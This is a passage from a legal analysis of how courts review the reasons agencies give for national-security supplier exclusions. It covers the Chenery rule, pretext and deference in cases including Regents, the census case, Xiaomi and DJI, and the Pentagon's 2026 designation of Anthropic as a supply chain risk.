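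Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented on this point, arguing that the Court's precedents bar only after-the-fact explanations by lawyers and judges. Nielsen ran the department, she had the authority to end DACA, and her memo was an official statement of why it was ending. It made little sense, he wrote, to refuse to consider a Cabinet secretary's explanation and then send the case back so that the same department could explain itself. He thought the only result would be delay. Roberts answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker," and that the reasons for the rule apply as much to officials as to lawyers.

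Kavanaugh has a point about the waste, and a later memo by the responsible official is a much better guide to an agency's thinking than a brief. But his argument would probably help the government less in a supplier case than in *Regents*. He accepted that courts may be stricter when an agency decides the rights of a particular party, because such decisions involve due process. Designating a single AI company looks more like that than like ending a nationwide program. Roberts did not accept the distinction, so neither opinion gives much support to a Secretary who designates a company first and signs the reasons after it sues.

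### When the reason is on time but not real

An agency can satisfy the Chenery rule with a reason that it gave when it made the decision and that the record supports, but still lose because that reason was a pretext for the real one. The Supreme Court found pretext in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a case about the census.

In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Court found the decision reasonable on that explanation, because Ross had weighed the Census Bureau's warning that some households would not respond and had given reasons for accepting the risk.

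Roberts concluded that Ross's voting rights reason for adding the citizenship question "seems to have been contrived." Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing in the record connected it to voting rights at that stage. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question and saw it as his job to "find the best rationale." The director tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office to request citizenship data, without success. The Justice Department's civil rights staff became interested only after Ross contacted the Attorney General, and Commerce staff contributed heavily to the Justice Department's letter requesting the data. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined.

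The challengers learned much of this because of a late explanation. After they sued, the government filed a second memo from Ross, meant to give background, which disclosed that he had been considering adding the question before the Justice Department asked for it. The challengers argued that the record must be incomplete. The trial judge agreed, and more than 12,000 pages were added to it.

Roberts kept the holding narrow. He wrote that a court may not reject a stated reason merely because the agency had other reasons it did not mention, or because politics influenced the decision. He listed national security among the unstated considerations that routinely affect policy. But Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, thought the holding would transform administrative law. He wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate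 reason. He added that opponents can accuse officials of bad motives in almost any important decision.

To prove pretext, an AI company must therefore show that the security concern played no real part in the decision. Evidence that officials disliked the company does not prove this by itself. If the company was excluded partly for criticizing the government, it will usually do better with a First Amendment retaliation claim, where a mixed motive can be enough.

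### When a court may look outside the record

The census case shows two ways a court can look beyond the file an agency hands over. The first is to complete the record. If an official considered a document that the agency left out, the document belongs in the record, and a judge can order the agency to add it. Agencies usually resist when the missing documents are internal drafts or advice.

The other option is to question the officials. Judges normally avoid this, and the Court in *Overton Park* required "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" if the agency had made findings when it made its decision. In the census case, the justices thought the trial judge had allowed depositions too early, before the additional pages justified them. An agency that gave no explanation has less protection, since questioning the decision-makers may be the only way to learn what they considered.

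The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind Judge Lin, also lets a judge consider outside material to understand a technical subject or to see whether the agency overlooked a relevant factor. The second exception can defeat the rule if a judge applies it loosely, because a challenger can describe almost any new study as something the agency overlooked. The material may show that the agency missed a question, but the judge should not use it to answer the question herself. A judge may also consider evidence of the challenger's own losses, because a company needs it to show that it has a right to sue and the agency's file would seldom contain it.

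Some trial judges are much less strict. Gavoor (2018) describes one who let both sides add whatever they wanted to an administrative record because she would not know what mattered until she read it. She said she would not necessarily rely on it. This practice may be harmless with a careful judge, but it makes it hard to tell later which documents influenced the result.

### Five documents about one banned model

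Suppose an invented agency, the Federal Harbor Office, schedules ship inspections with an AI model called Tern. On May 12 its administrator signs an order barring Tern from the agency's computers. The order's only stated reason is that the developer can replace the model remotely without the agency's approval, so a tampered version could get in unnoticed. The developer sues on June 2. By September the judge has the order and five other documents that the government wants to use to defend it.

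| Date | Document | Usable to uphold the order? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 20 | An engineer's report describing how the developer sends updates | Yes | The administrator had it when she decided, and it supports the reason she gave. |
| June 30 | The administrator's declaration, saying that "remotely" in the order meant the overnight updates described in the report | Yes, read critically | It explains a reason already in the order. |
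| July 14 | The security chief's declaration that a foreign fund owns a fifth of the developer | No | It adds a new reason. The agency knew about the fund in May but did not rely on it. |
| August 8 | A laboratory test that found malicious code in a Tern update | No | It supports the stated reason, but it did not exist on May 12. |
| September 1 | The government's brief, arguing that Tern also makes too many scheduling errors | No | The lawyers thought of this reason. They can still argue from the April report. |

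The August test is the hardest for the judge to disregard, because it suggests that the administrator was right. But the judge is deciding whether the administrator had good reason to act in May. The agency does not have to wait for the judgment to protect itself. It can issue a new order in August that relies on the test, and on the foreign fund if it chooses. The developer would then know what it had to answer.

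Suppose the developer obtains a May 3 email that the agency left out of the record. In it, the administrator complains that the developer's chief executive criticized her in a congressional hearing, and she asks her staff for a security reason to drop Tern. The developer would cite the email as proof of pretext. That would help its case and might persuade the judge to allow depositions, but the engineer had raised the problem with updates two weeks before the email. The judge could well conclude that the administrator was angry but also worried about the updates, which is not pretext. If the engineer had written the report on May 10, after the email, the situation would look much more like the census case.

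### Does the rule only reward paperwork?

Justice Hugo Black made the main criticism of the Chenery rule in his 1943 dissent. He wrote that the Court could make the SEC "use more words," but that he could hardly imagine how they would make its purpose clearer, and he predicted that demands for detailed findings would bog agencies down. He was partly right, since the SEC wrote a longer opinion, reached the same result, and won more than four years after it had lost. In "Chenery Revisited" (1969), Judge Henry Friendly looked for cases in which sending a decision back to the agency would be pointless. The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley argued in "The Procedure Fetish" (2019) that American administrative law relies too heavily on procedural rules, which make it harder for government to do its job and do less for its legitimacy than lawyers suppose.

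Delay does more harm in security cases because, if a court cancels a sound exclusion over a poor memo, a dangerous product may return to government systems while officials rewrite the memo. The rule also gives agency lawyers a reason to put every conceivable justification into the original document, in case a judge rejects the best one, which makes it harder for readers to see why the agency acted.

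One reply is that the rule places little burden on an honest agency. If officials had a reason when they acted, they can write it down in a few pages. Frankfurter said that he was not asking for "artistic refinement." An agency that must act within hours can give a short explanation and expand on it later, as the bank case allows, but it cannot come up with its reason during the lawsuit.

Another reply is that an agency does not always reach the same result the second time. Two weeks after the Supreme Court rejected his explanation, Ross's department gave up on the citizenship question because the census forms had to go to the printer. Officials may also be unwilling to publicly give the reason that would survive review. Benjamin Eidelson, a law professor who co-wrote a brief for one group of challengers in *Regents*, made this a central defense of the rule. His *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking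 Regents* (2020) supported the Court's refusal to consider Nielsen's later justifications, and his 2021 article in the *Yale Law Journal* argued that both *Regents* and the census case make officials take public responsibility for their choices. Duke had said that the law left her no option. To end DACA as a matter of policy, someone in the administration would have had to say openly that they wanted to end it.

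The paperwork objection is strongest when an agency had a real reason but expressed it badly, and much weaker when the file contains no reason. Black himself seems to have seen the difference. In *Overton Park*, near the end of his career, he complained of "too-late formulations" that apparently came from the government's lawyers, and he wanted the case sent all the way back to the Secretary. Apart from those formulations, he found "not one word" in the record showing that the Secretary had tried to obey the statute.

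## How far courts defer to national security judgments

Once a judge knows which reasons she may consider, she has to decide how skeptically to read them. In security cases, judges usually give extra weight to the official's view, a practice called deference. How much weight they give depends on which part of the decision they are reviewing. An official deciding whether a supplier is a security risk interprets what the statute counts as a risk, finds facts about the supplier, predicts what it might do, and picks a response. Judges interpret the statute themselves, and they defer most on the prediction and the response.

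### The meaning of the statute

From 1984 until 2024, under a Supreme Court decision called *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over whether an agency could make fishing companies pay for the federal observers on their boats. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the APA requires judges to use independent judgment on questions of law, and he made no exception for national security. Judges can still learn from an agency's reading, especially one that it adopted when the law was new and has kept ever since.

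The judge therefore decides whether "an adversary" in Section 3252 can mean an American company in a contract dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon knows far more than she does about sabotage, but that knowledge doesn't help much in working out what Congress meant by "adversary."

Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia took this approach in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), in which the drone maker DJI challenged its listing as a Chinese military company. Section 1260H covers companies "directly or indirectly owned, controlled, or beneficially owned by" arms of the Chinese military. The Pentagon found that DJI qualified because Chengtong, a state investment group, held some of its shares, and argued that owning something simply means possessing it. Friedman held that the phrase requires some degree of control, and the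 Pentagon did not know how many shares Chengtong had. He accepted the Pentagon's reading of another clause because he thought it was the better one. That clause covers Chinese government assistance through science programs that military planners started, and he held that the assistance itself need not have a military purpose.

Congress can still give an agency discretion to decide what a law covers. The version of Section 1260H that Friedman applied ended its list of qualifying companies with "any other entities the Secretary determines is appropriate," a clause the Pentagon did not use against DJI. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge interpreting such a clause decides how far the discretion extends and whether the agency reasoned sensibly within it. Some justices would readily find such discretion in security laws. In a 2025 case about telephone subsidies, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately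 that Congress usually means to give the president substantial flexibility to protect the country. To uphold the Pentagon's view of an unclear statute, a court must now find that Congress left the question to the Pentagon, not just that the view is reasonable.

### What has already happened

Security agencies have a lot of freedom in deciding which evidence to believe. DJI wrote to the Pentagon in 2023 and 2024 that Chengtong was no longer an investor. The Pentagon relied instead on a commercial database that still listed the stake, partly because DJI's letters were unsworn. Judge Friedman allowed this. DJI submitted a sworn declaration about the stake only during the lawsuit, so the record rule kept it out.

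But the agency must have some evidence that supports the finding. The Pentagon said DJI was affiliated with China's industry ministry because a DJI employee had led part of a ministry research project, which he left in 2022, and because DJI had helped draft a safety standard for civilian drones. Friedman found that this evidence did not show a close relationship, even with deference. The Pentagon also tied DJI to a zone in the city of Xi'an that promotes cooperation between civilian and military industry. It relied on a 2019 announcement that DJI planned to build there, and implied in its report that a DJI headquarters more than 1,000 miles away was in Xi'an. When the Pentagon argued that security information is hard to get, Friedman agreed but said the APA still applied.

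DJI did rent an office in the Xi'an zone, as its own complaint said. But because the Pentagon had not cited the office in its decision, Friedman refused to let it rely on the admission afterward, and the finding failed even though it may have been true.

### What might happen

Courts defer more to predictions because judges usually have no way to test them. The usual starting point is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job as a laborer at a Trident submarine base after the Navy denied him a security clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking problems. An appeals court held that the federal employment board hearing his case could review the merits of the denial, but the Supreme Court reversed, 5–3. Justice Harry Blackmun explained that a clearance decision is an attempt to predict "possible future behavior," not a judgment of character, and that an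 "outside nonexpert body" cannot sensibly decide whether the agency should have felt confident in its prediction.

Blackmun also wrote that courts are reluctant to intrude in military and security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise." Congress did so for Section 4713 cases by listing the grounds on which the D.C. Circuit must overturn an exclusion, including a lack of support in the record.

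In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court extended its deference on national security to the government's inferences from evidence. An American human rights group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States lists as a terrorist organization, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. Federal law makes it a crime to give such groups "material support," including training. The government argued that even peaceful help could free up a group's resources for violence and lend the group legitimacy, citing a State Department official's affidavit and findings by Congress. The Court agreed, 6–3. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" before judges give weight to its conclusions. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer objected that the government had offered no real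 evidence that teaching people to petition the United Nations would help terrorists.

Roberts also wrote that security concerns do not justify "abdication of the judicial role," and that the Court does not defer to the government on what the First Amendment means.

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court applied the same approach to a technology company. Congress had ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to sell the app or have it shut out of the United States, partly because China could use it to collect data on 170 million Americans. TikTok objected that the government had not shown that China had done this. The justices upheld the law without dissent, relying only on public evidence. They gave the government's "informed judgment" substantial respect and asked only whether its fear was a reasonable inference from substantial evidence.

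AI makes this harder because nobody can fully inspect a model, so an official can almost always say truthfully that it might behave unexpectedly. When the D.C. Circuit heard Anthropic's case in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor were sufficient reasons to see a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box." The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) pointed out in August that every advanced model is a black box in this sense, and concluded that the only reason specific to Anthropic was the Pentagon's loss of trust in the company. If a court defers to a prediction that would fit every supplier, officials can use that prediction against any supplier they dislike.

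### What to do about it

Judges are also reluctant to say that a milder response would have been enough. In *TikTok*, the company proposed several alternatives to a sale, but the Court said the government had latitude to choose among solutions, even if a judge would consider another one better.

The Court gave the president even more freedom in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018). After a review of how well foreign governments shared information about travelers, President Trump restricted entry from eight countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. The statute let him suspend the entry of foreigners whenever he found that their entry would harm the country's interests, and Roberts wrote that it "exudes deference to the President in every clause." The challengers pointed to Trump's campaign call for a ban on Muslims entering the country. The Court held 5–4 that it would uphold the policy if it could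 reasonably be understood to rest on a legitimate reason, and it accepted the security reason he had given.

*Hawaii* is the government's best precedent when officials have made hostile statements in public. But it concerned the admission of foreigners, an area where courts have long reviewed very little, so it is uncertain how far it applies elsewhere. In the Anthropic case, Judge Lin accepted that she owed the government deference on "weighty issues of national security," but she found that officials' words and conduct at the time showed another motive. She remarked that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing critics (quoted in Lee, Ramsden and Baptista 2026).

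Congress can limit officials' freedom to choose a response by making that choice part of the legal test, as it did with the condition about less intrusive measures in Sections 3252 and 4713. A judge may not substitute her own choice, but she can ask whether the official considered any alternatives. Section 1260H has no such condition. DJI objected that the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which it said had the same Chinese recognition as a technology center. Judge Garcia and his colleagues rejected the argument on appeal because the Pentagon had never considered those companies and did not have to investigate every similar firm before listing one.

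### Deference to a judgment that nobody explained

None of these four Supreme Court cases tested an agency's explanation under ordinary APA review. *Egan* concerned what an employment board could review. *Humanitarian Law Project* and *TikTok* concerned acts of Congress, which the Chenery rule does not cover, and *Hawaii* concerned a president, whom the APA does not cover. The cases offer guidance on how much a judge should trust a security judgment before her, but much less on how she should treat an agency whose file contains only a bare conclusion.

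One view is that courts owe deference only to a judgment that the official actually made and explained at the time. Judges defer because the official has knowledge and experience they lack. If he did not use that knowledge to reach the decision, the court has no expert judgment to defer to, and a government lawyer who supplies a reason later has no more expertise in sabotage than the judge. On this view deference and the Chenery rule support each other, since the rule limits review to the reasons the official gave and deference applies to the judgment behind them. The D.C. Circuit has combined the two in sanctions cases. In *Epsilon Electronics v. Treasury* (2017), it reviewed a $4 million fine on a company that had sold car stereos to a distributor in Dubai, which the Treasury inferred were going to Iran. The court accepted the inference for most of the shipments, but sent back the part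 of the decision on the last five because the Treasury had not explained why it discounted emails suggesting that those goods would be sold in Dubai.

The other view is that courts cannot hold security judgments to the ordinary standard of explanation. Judges developed that standard largely in cases about rules that agencies had studied for months or years. Security officials often have to act on fragments of information before they can confirm them. An experienced officer may have good grounds for suspicion that he can't explain step by step, and a full explanation may reveal a source. Wrongly keeping a supplier could also lead to deaths, a worse result than the financial loss from wrongly excluding one. Ordinary law already gives agencies some leeway, because a court will uphold a decision "of less than ideal clarity" if it can reasonably discern the agency's path.

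*Hawaii* partly supports this view. When the challengers argued that the president's findings were not detailed enough, Roberts doubted that the statute allowed judges to demand more, and noted that earlier presidents had sometimes explained such orders in a sentence or two. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that the report behind the worldwide review was only 17 pages long. Roberts replied that page count is a poor guide to a report's substance.

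The supply chain laws fit the second view less well than the immigration statute does, because they require a written determination. The better arguments for that view concern how long an explanation must be and how much proof it needs, but they do not show why a judge should supply a reason when the official gave none. Secrecy is a weaker excuse than it seems, because Section 1260H and Section 4713 both allow the government to show classified material to the court alone.

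### Two lists of Chinese military companies

On January 14, 2021, six days before the first Trump administration ended, the Pentagon added the smartphone maker Xiaomi to its list of "Communist Chinese military companies" under a 1999 defense law. The listing barred Americans from buying the company's shares. The Pentagon gave no reasons at the time. After Xiaomi sued, the government produced the two-page memo behind the decision, which relied on two facts from Xiaomi's 2019 annual report. The first was that the company planned to invest heavily in AI and 5G, which the Pentagon called essential to modern military operations. The second was that its chief executive, Lei Jun, had received an award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics," which the memo linked to China's industry ministry.

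Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing on March 12, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021). He accepted that security cases call for "heightened deference" and still found that the Pentagon would probably lose on every point he considered:

- **Explanation.** The memo recited the legal test, stated the two facts and announced that Xiaomi met the test, without connecting them. It also misquoted the law in a way that made it broader.
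- **Statute.** The Pentagon argued that a company is "affiliated with" the Chinese state if the two share a purpose or are closely associated. Contreras held that the term requires effective control or common ownership, a definition that the Pentagon used in its own regulations.
- **Evidence.** Competing phones had AI and 5G features too, so Xiaomi had to invest in them to stay in business. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received Lei's award, including the maker of a well-known chili sauce and a producer of infant formula.

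Contreras worried that the Pentagon's reasoning about AI could extend to any Chinese company whose technology has a military use, and perhaps to American companies with Chinese subsidiaries. The government's lawyers conceded that they could not identify any technology that Xiaomi had transferred to the Chinese state. The Pentagon had also not used the power for almost twenty years before 2020, which made him doubt that the national security stakes were high.

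One weakness of the ruling is that Contreras learned about the other award winners from a declaration Xiaomi filed in court. The Pentagon did not have the declaration when it made its decision, and a strict reading of the record rule would have excluded it. Even without the declaration, the memo would probably have failed, because it never explained how either fact met the legal test. Another Chinese technology company, Luokung, won a similar injunction that spring, according to the Federalist Society's *Injunctions Highlight Challenge Targeting China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*. In May the Pentagon agreed to take Xiaomi off the list, as the law firm Wiley Rein reported in *US Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi from Communist Chinese Military Company List* (2021).

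DJI lost in the same courthouse four years later, although Friedman rejected three of the Pentagon's four grounds for listing it. Section 1260H is broader than the 1999 law, and one valid ground for calling DJI a "military-civil fusion contributor" was enough. The Pentagon had also written a report with sources, to which Friedman could defer. He accepted its inference that DJI was receiving state benefits because the record showed that the company had long applied for and received subsidies.

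Friedman next reviewed the finding that DJI contributed to China's defense industry, for which the Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation. Without reading the secret version, he relied on evidence elsewhere in the record that Russian and Ukrainian forces had fitted DJI drones with explosives. He held that a product with substantial military use was enough to support the finding, applying the test he had set in a case brought by the sensor maker Hesai.

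The appeals court reversed that part in August 2026. Garcia called it a "straightforward violation" of the Chenery rule. The evidence about drones might well have supported the finding, but nobody outside the Pentagon knew whether the blacked-out pages mentioned it. Garcia sent the question back to Friedman, who may now read the classified pages. In the same opinion, Garcia's panel gave "substantial deference" to the Pentagon's inference about subsidies, where it could see the reasoning, but it refused to fill in reasoning it could not see.

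The Pentagon had meanwhile listed DJI again in June 2026 and published new grounds, including an affiliation with China's armed police. Garcia did not decide whether those grounds were sound. Congress had also helped the Pentagon by amending Section 1260H in 2024. "Affiliated with" now means a close formal or informal association, which is nearly the definition that the Pentagon had unsuccessfully asked Contreras to adopt.

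### Who should bear the risk of a mistake

In March 2026, 149 former federal and state judges filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. They asked judges not to defer to the executive just because it invokes national security (Foretek, 2026). According to Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that wrote the brief, they argued that ordinary judicial review has no "national security" exception and that courts must say what the law is. They also argued that the law does not let the government call an American business a supply chain risk over a contract dispute.

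Justice Robert Jackson made the classic argument for deference in *Chicago & Southern Air Lines v. Waterman* (1948), in which the Supreme Court refused to review a decision about overseas airline routes that the president had approved. Jackson wrote that judges have "neither aptitude, facilities nor responsibility" for such decisions, which belong to people who answer to the voters. A judge who wrongly restores a dangerous supplier does not have to run the military operation that follows, and voters cannot remove her. The D.C. Circuit majority reasoned similarly in September when it treated balancing the risks of a new technology as the Secretary's job.

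The former judges are right that no such exception exists, but the government could concede this and lose little, because a court can review a decision and still accept almost anything the official says. Jackson's argument is persuasive about whether a supplier might sabotage a system and how much risk the military should take, but much less so about what "adversary" means or whether the official considered a milder measure, because judges handle questions like those in every field.

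The argument from responsibility also leaves out who bears the loss when officials are wrong. Xiaomi lost about $10 billion in market value in the weeks after its listing, and it could not have recovered that loss from the government, which is generally immune from such claims. An official who lists the wrong company bears none of that loss, and voters can hardly hold him to account for a decision he has not explained.

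Judges on the same court disagree about how much to defer. In three major cases since 2018, the D.C. Circuit reversed earlier rulings that had sided with the executive, which is why Morse predicts that Anthropic will get a rehearing.

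## How the Pentagon recorded its reasons for excluding Anthropic

Almost all of the Pentagon's reasons for excluding Anthropic come from a few documents, most of which officials wrote after announcing the decision. Judge Lin's opinions of March 26 and August 27, 2026 establish who wrote what and when. The parties disputed little of this chronology but disagreed about what a court should infer from it.

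### The contract terms in dispute

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir, a data analysis contractor. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, models that Anthropic built for national security work. Their usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These two limits existed only in the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically and had no direct view of how the military used its models.

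The Pentagon at first accepted the limits, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to Anthropic's *Complaint* (2026), Claude was reportedly the only frontier model (one of the most advanced general-purpose AI models) on the department's classified systems.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them in a long email exchange with Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing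 law did not address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies, and gave an interview to *The New York Times* on February 12. Michael complained to reporters about a company that would sell the department AI and then not "let it do Department of War things."

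### The ultimatum and the announcement

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. According to Heck's sworn account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not suggest that the models were unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defense, to get Claude without the restrictions.

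Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

President Trump posted at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. He accused Anthropic of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the department and allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies, such as the Pentagon, that were already using its products. In his own post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and "corporate virtue-signaling," and of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He directed his department to designate Anthropic and ended with "This decision is final." Neither man mentioned sabotage, hidden code or any technical weakness in Claude.

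### The papers in order

| Date (2026) | Document | Before the February 27 announcement? | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to February | Emails between Amodei and Michael | Yes | Arguments over contract terms and draft language |
| February 26 | A vendor's preliminary due diligence report on Anthropic | Yes, by one day | No evidence of the risks the Pentagon later cited, according to Judge Lin |
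| February 27 | Posts by Trump and Hegseth | This was the announcement | Accusations about Anthropic's attitude and its contract terms |
| March 2 | Michael memo | No | The Pentagon's full explanation |
| March 3 | Recommendation by two senior officials, Hegseth's determination, and notices to Congress | No | The legal conclusions, with the Michael memo attached to the recommendation |
| March 4 | Email from Michael to Amodei | No | Michael's opinion that they were "very close" to a contract |
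| March 5 | Memorandum from the department's chief information officer | No | An instruction to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| March 17 | Michael's first declaration | No; Anthropic had sued on March 9 | A warning that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude around an operation |
| March 24 | Michael's second declaration | No | A narrower warning about future versions of the model |

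On March 4, Anthropic received two letters, one under each statute. The letters stated Hegseth's conclusions but not the facts behind them. Anthropic first saw the Michael memo on March 17, when the government filed its brief opposing an injunction. Anthropic (2026) noted in its D.C. Circuit brief that it did not receive the Section 4713 determination until March 19, ten days after it sued.

News reports raise a question about the date of the designation. A few hours after the February 27 posts, Amodei sent his staff an angry message accusing the department of lying about its new deal with OpenAI, a rival developer. The Information, a technology news site, published the message on March 4 in the article that Michael later cited in his declaration. Semafor reported that the leak infuriated the administration and encouraged officials to carry out the threatened designation. But Hegseth's determination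 is dated March 3, and Judge Lin found no sign in the record that the government knew of the message by then. If Semafor's account is right, either the leak affected only the delivery of the letters or officials finished the paperwork after the date on it. Amodei (2026) apologized for the message the day after the leak, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*.

### Michael's reasons and the evidence for each

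Michael had been a principal negotiator with Anthropic. He wrote that the company's "risk level escalated" during the talks, from a manageable business dispute to an "unacceptable national security threat," and he listed the steps in that escalation.

He first wrote that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" by insisting on contract restrictions that went beyond the law, and that this met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The record shows that Anthropic did insist on the two limits. But they had applied since the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, and the department had cleared the company for top secret work while they were in force. Judge Lin also read Section 3252 as covering covert acts, such as planting malicious code, which would exclude a supplier's open refusal of a contract term.

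Michael next claimed that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role in the operational decision chain." The memo did not say when or how. In his March 24 declaration, he explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 4 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic offered this as a way to relax its policy, and it denies ever wanting a say in operations. A commander might still reasonably object to calling a supplier during a battle, which is a good reason to buy a different product but not evidence that Anthropic would tamper with its own.

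The memo also criticized Anthropic for using the negotiations for its "own public relations" and for behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press." Amodei had spoken publicly, but so had Hegseth and Michael. This reason hurt the government most in court because Judge Lin treated it as direct evidence that officials were punishing the company for protected speech.

Finally, Michael wrote that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although the contract clearly allowed it. According to his March 17 declaration, an unnamed Anthropic executive had commented to a software vendor that supported the operation. Judge Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop the use, and Amodei had told the department before February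 27 that the company did not object to it. Parloff (2026) reported in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* that the Justice Department's lawyer, James Harlow, said at a July 30 hearing that the details were unsuitable for the public record. Harlow also said that the executive had questioned whether the use was proper, and that the question itself had worried the prime contractor.

This is probably the government's strongest point, because it is the only sign that Anthropic took an interest in a live operation, and the D.C. Circuit later gave weight to a similar dispute. But the only public evidence for it is Michael's secondhand description of one remark.

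The rest of the memo concerned the technology. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations." He also wrote that the company could poison its training data, or that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. The department, he wrote, would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party." The record did not describe any way Anthropic could do these things to a model already in military hands.

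### What a developer can do to a model it has delivered

A language model consists mainly of its weights, numbers set in training that determine how it responds. When Anthropic supplies Claude for classified work, contractors run a copy on cloud systems with no connection to outside networks. The weights then stay the same and Claude does not learn from the prompts that soldiers type, so it cannot drift by itself. Anthropic cannot alter the copy, shut it off, or read the prompts. Claude Gov includes a safeguard that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the safeguard cannot affect what the model does.

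To update Claude, Anthropic also has to train a new model and deliver it as a complete replacement, because it cannot patch Claude as a software company patches a program. Before anyone uses the new version, the cloud providers and the department test it with prompts that resemble real tasks, as they did in June and November 2025. The department decides whether and when to install it.

These facts come mostly from sworn statements by Anthropic's Thiyagu Ramasamy, and the government did not rebut them. They rule out Michael's most alarming scenario, in which the company switches Claude off during a battle. Anthropic could still train something unwanted into the next model, and testers might miss a behavior that appears only in circumstances they never try. But every AI developer poses the same risk, and the department can avoid it by keeping the version it has.

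The government's account of the risk changed as these facts came out. In his March 17 declaration, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off "before or during a military operation." The government's 40-page brief of the same day relied on the fear that Anthropic could disable its technology in wartime (Frenkel, 2026, *U.S. says Anthropic is an ‘unacceptable’ national security risk*). Anthropic responded with sworn statements about how deployment works. In his March 24 declaration, Michael dropped the claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. At a hearing that afternoon, the government's lawyer said he did not know of any way Anthropic could modify Claude without the department's consent, and that the department was conducting an audit to find out. By summer, the government was arguing that real-time access "is not DoW's true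 concern" and that the threat was "model poisoning."

Judge Lin treated this as a case of shifting justifications, which is fair but somewhat overstated. Michael's memo had mentioned an "unapproved, vendor-side modification", and the two officials who recommended the designation on March 3 had relied on Anthropic's "ability and necessity to continuously update" its product. The update risk was therefore in the papers from the start, and the Chenery rule did not prevent the government from defending it. But the government did abandon the larger of its two reasons. Hegseth had acted on a memo that contained both, and a court cannot know whether he would have made the same decision if he had known that the abandoned reason was wrong.

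### The March injunction

Two days after the hearing, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the president's order to the agencies, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, she found that Anthropic was likely to win its claims of retaliation for speech, denial of due process and violation of the APA. The injunction restored the situation before the February 27 posts but did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. She set a nominal bond of $100 and delayed the injunction for a week so that the government could ask an appeals court to block it. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

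At the hearing, the government's lawyer agreed that the ban in Hegseth's post on contractors' dealings with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all." When Lin asked why Hegseth would post it, the lawyer answered, "I don't know."

The government then certified its full record, and both sides asked for a final ruling. According to Parloff, Lin said at the July hearing that the record looked much the same as in March and the government's position had, if anything, worsened.

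### The August ruling on the Pentagon's reasons

On August 27 Judge Lin held that the Section 3252 designation was contrary to the statute and arbitrary and capricious. Some of her findings concerned steps the Pentagon had skipped, and others concerned whether its stated reason was the real one.

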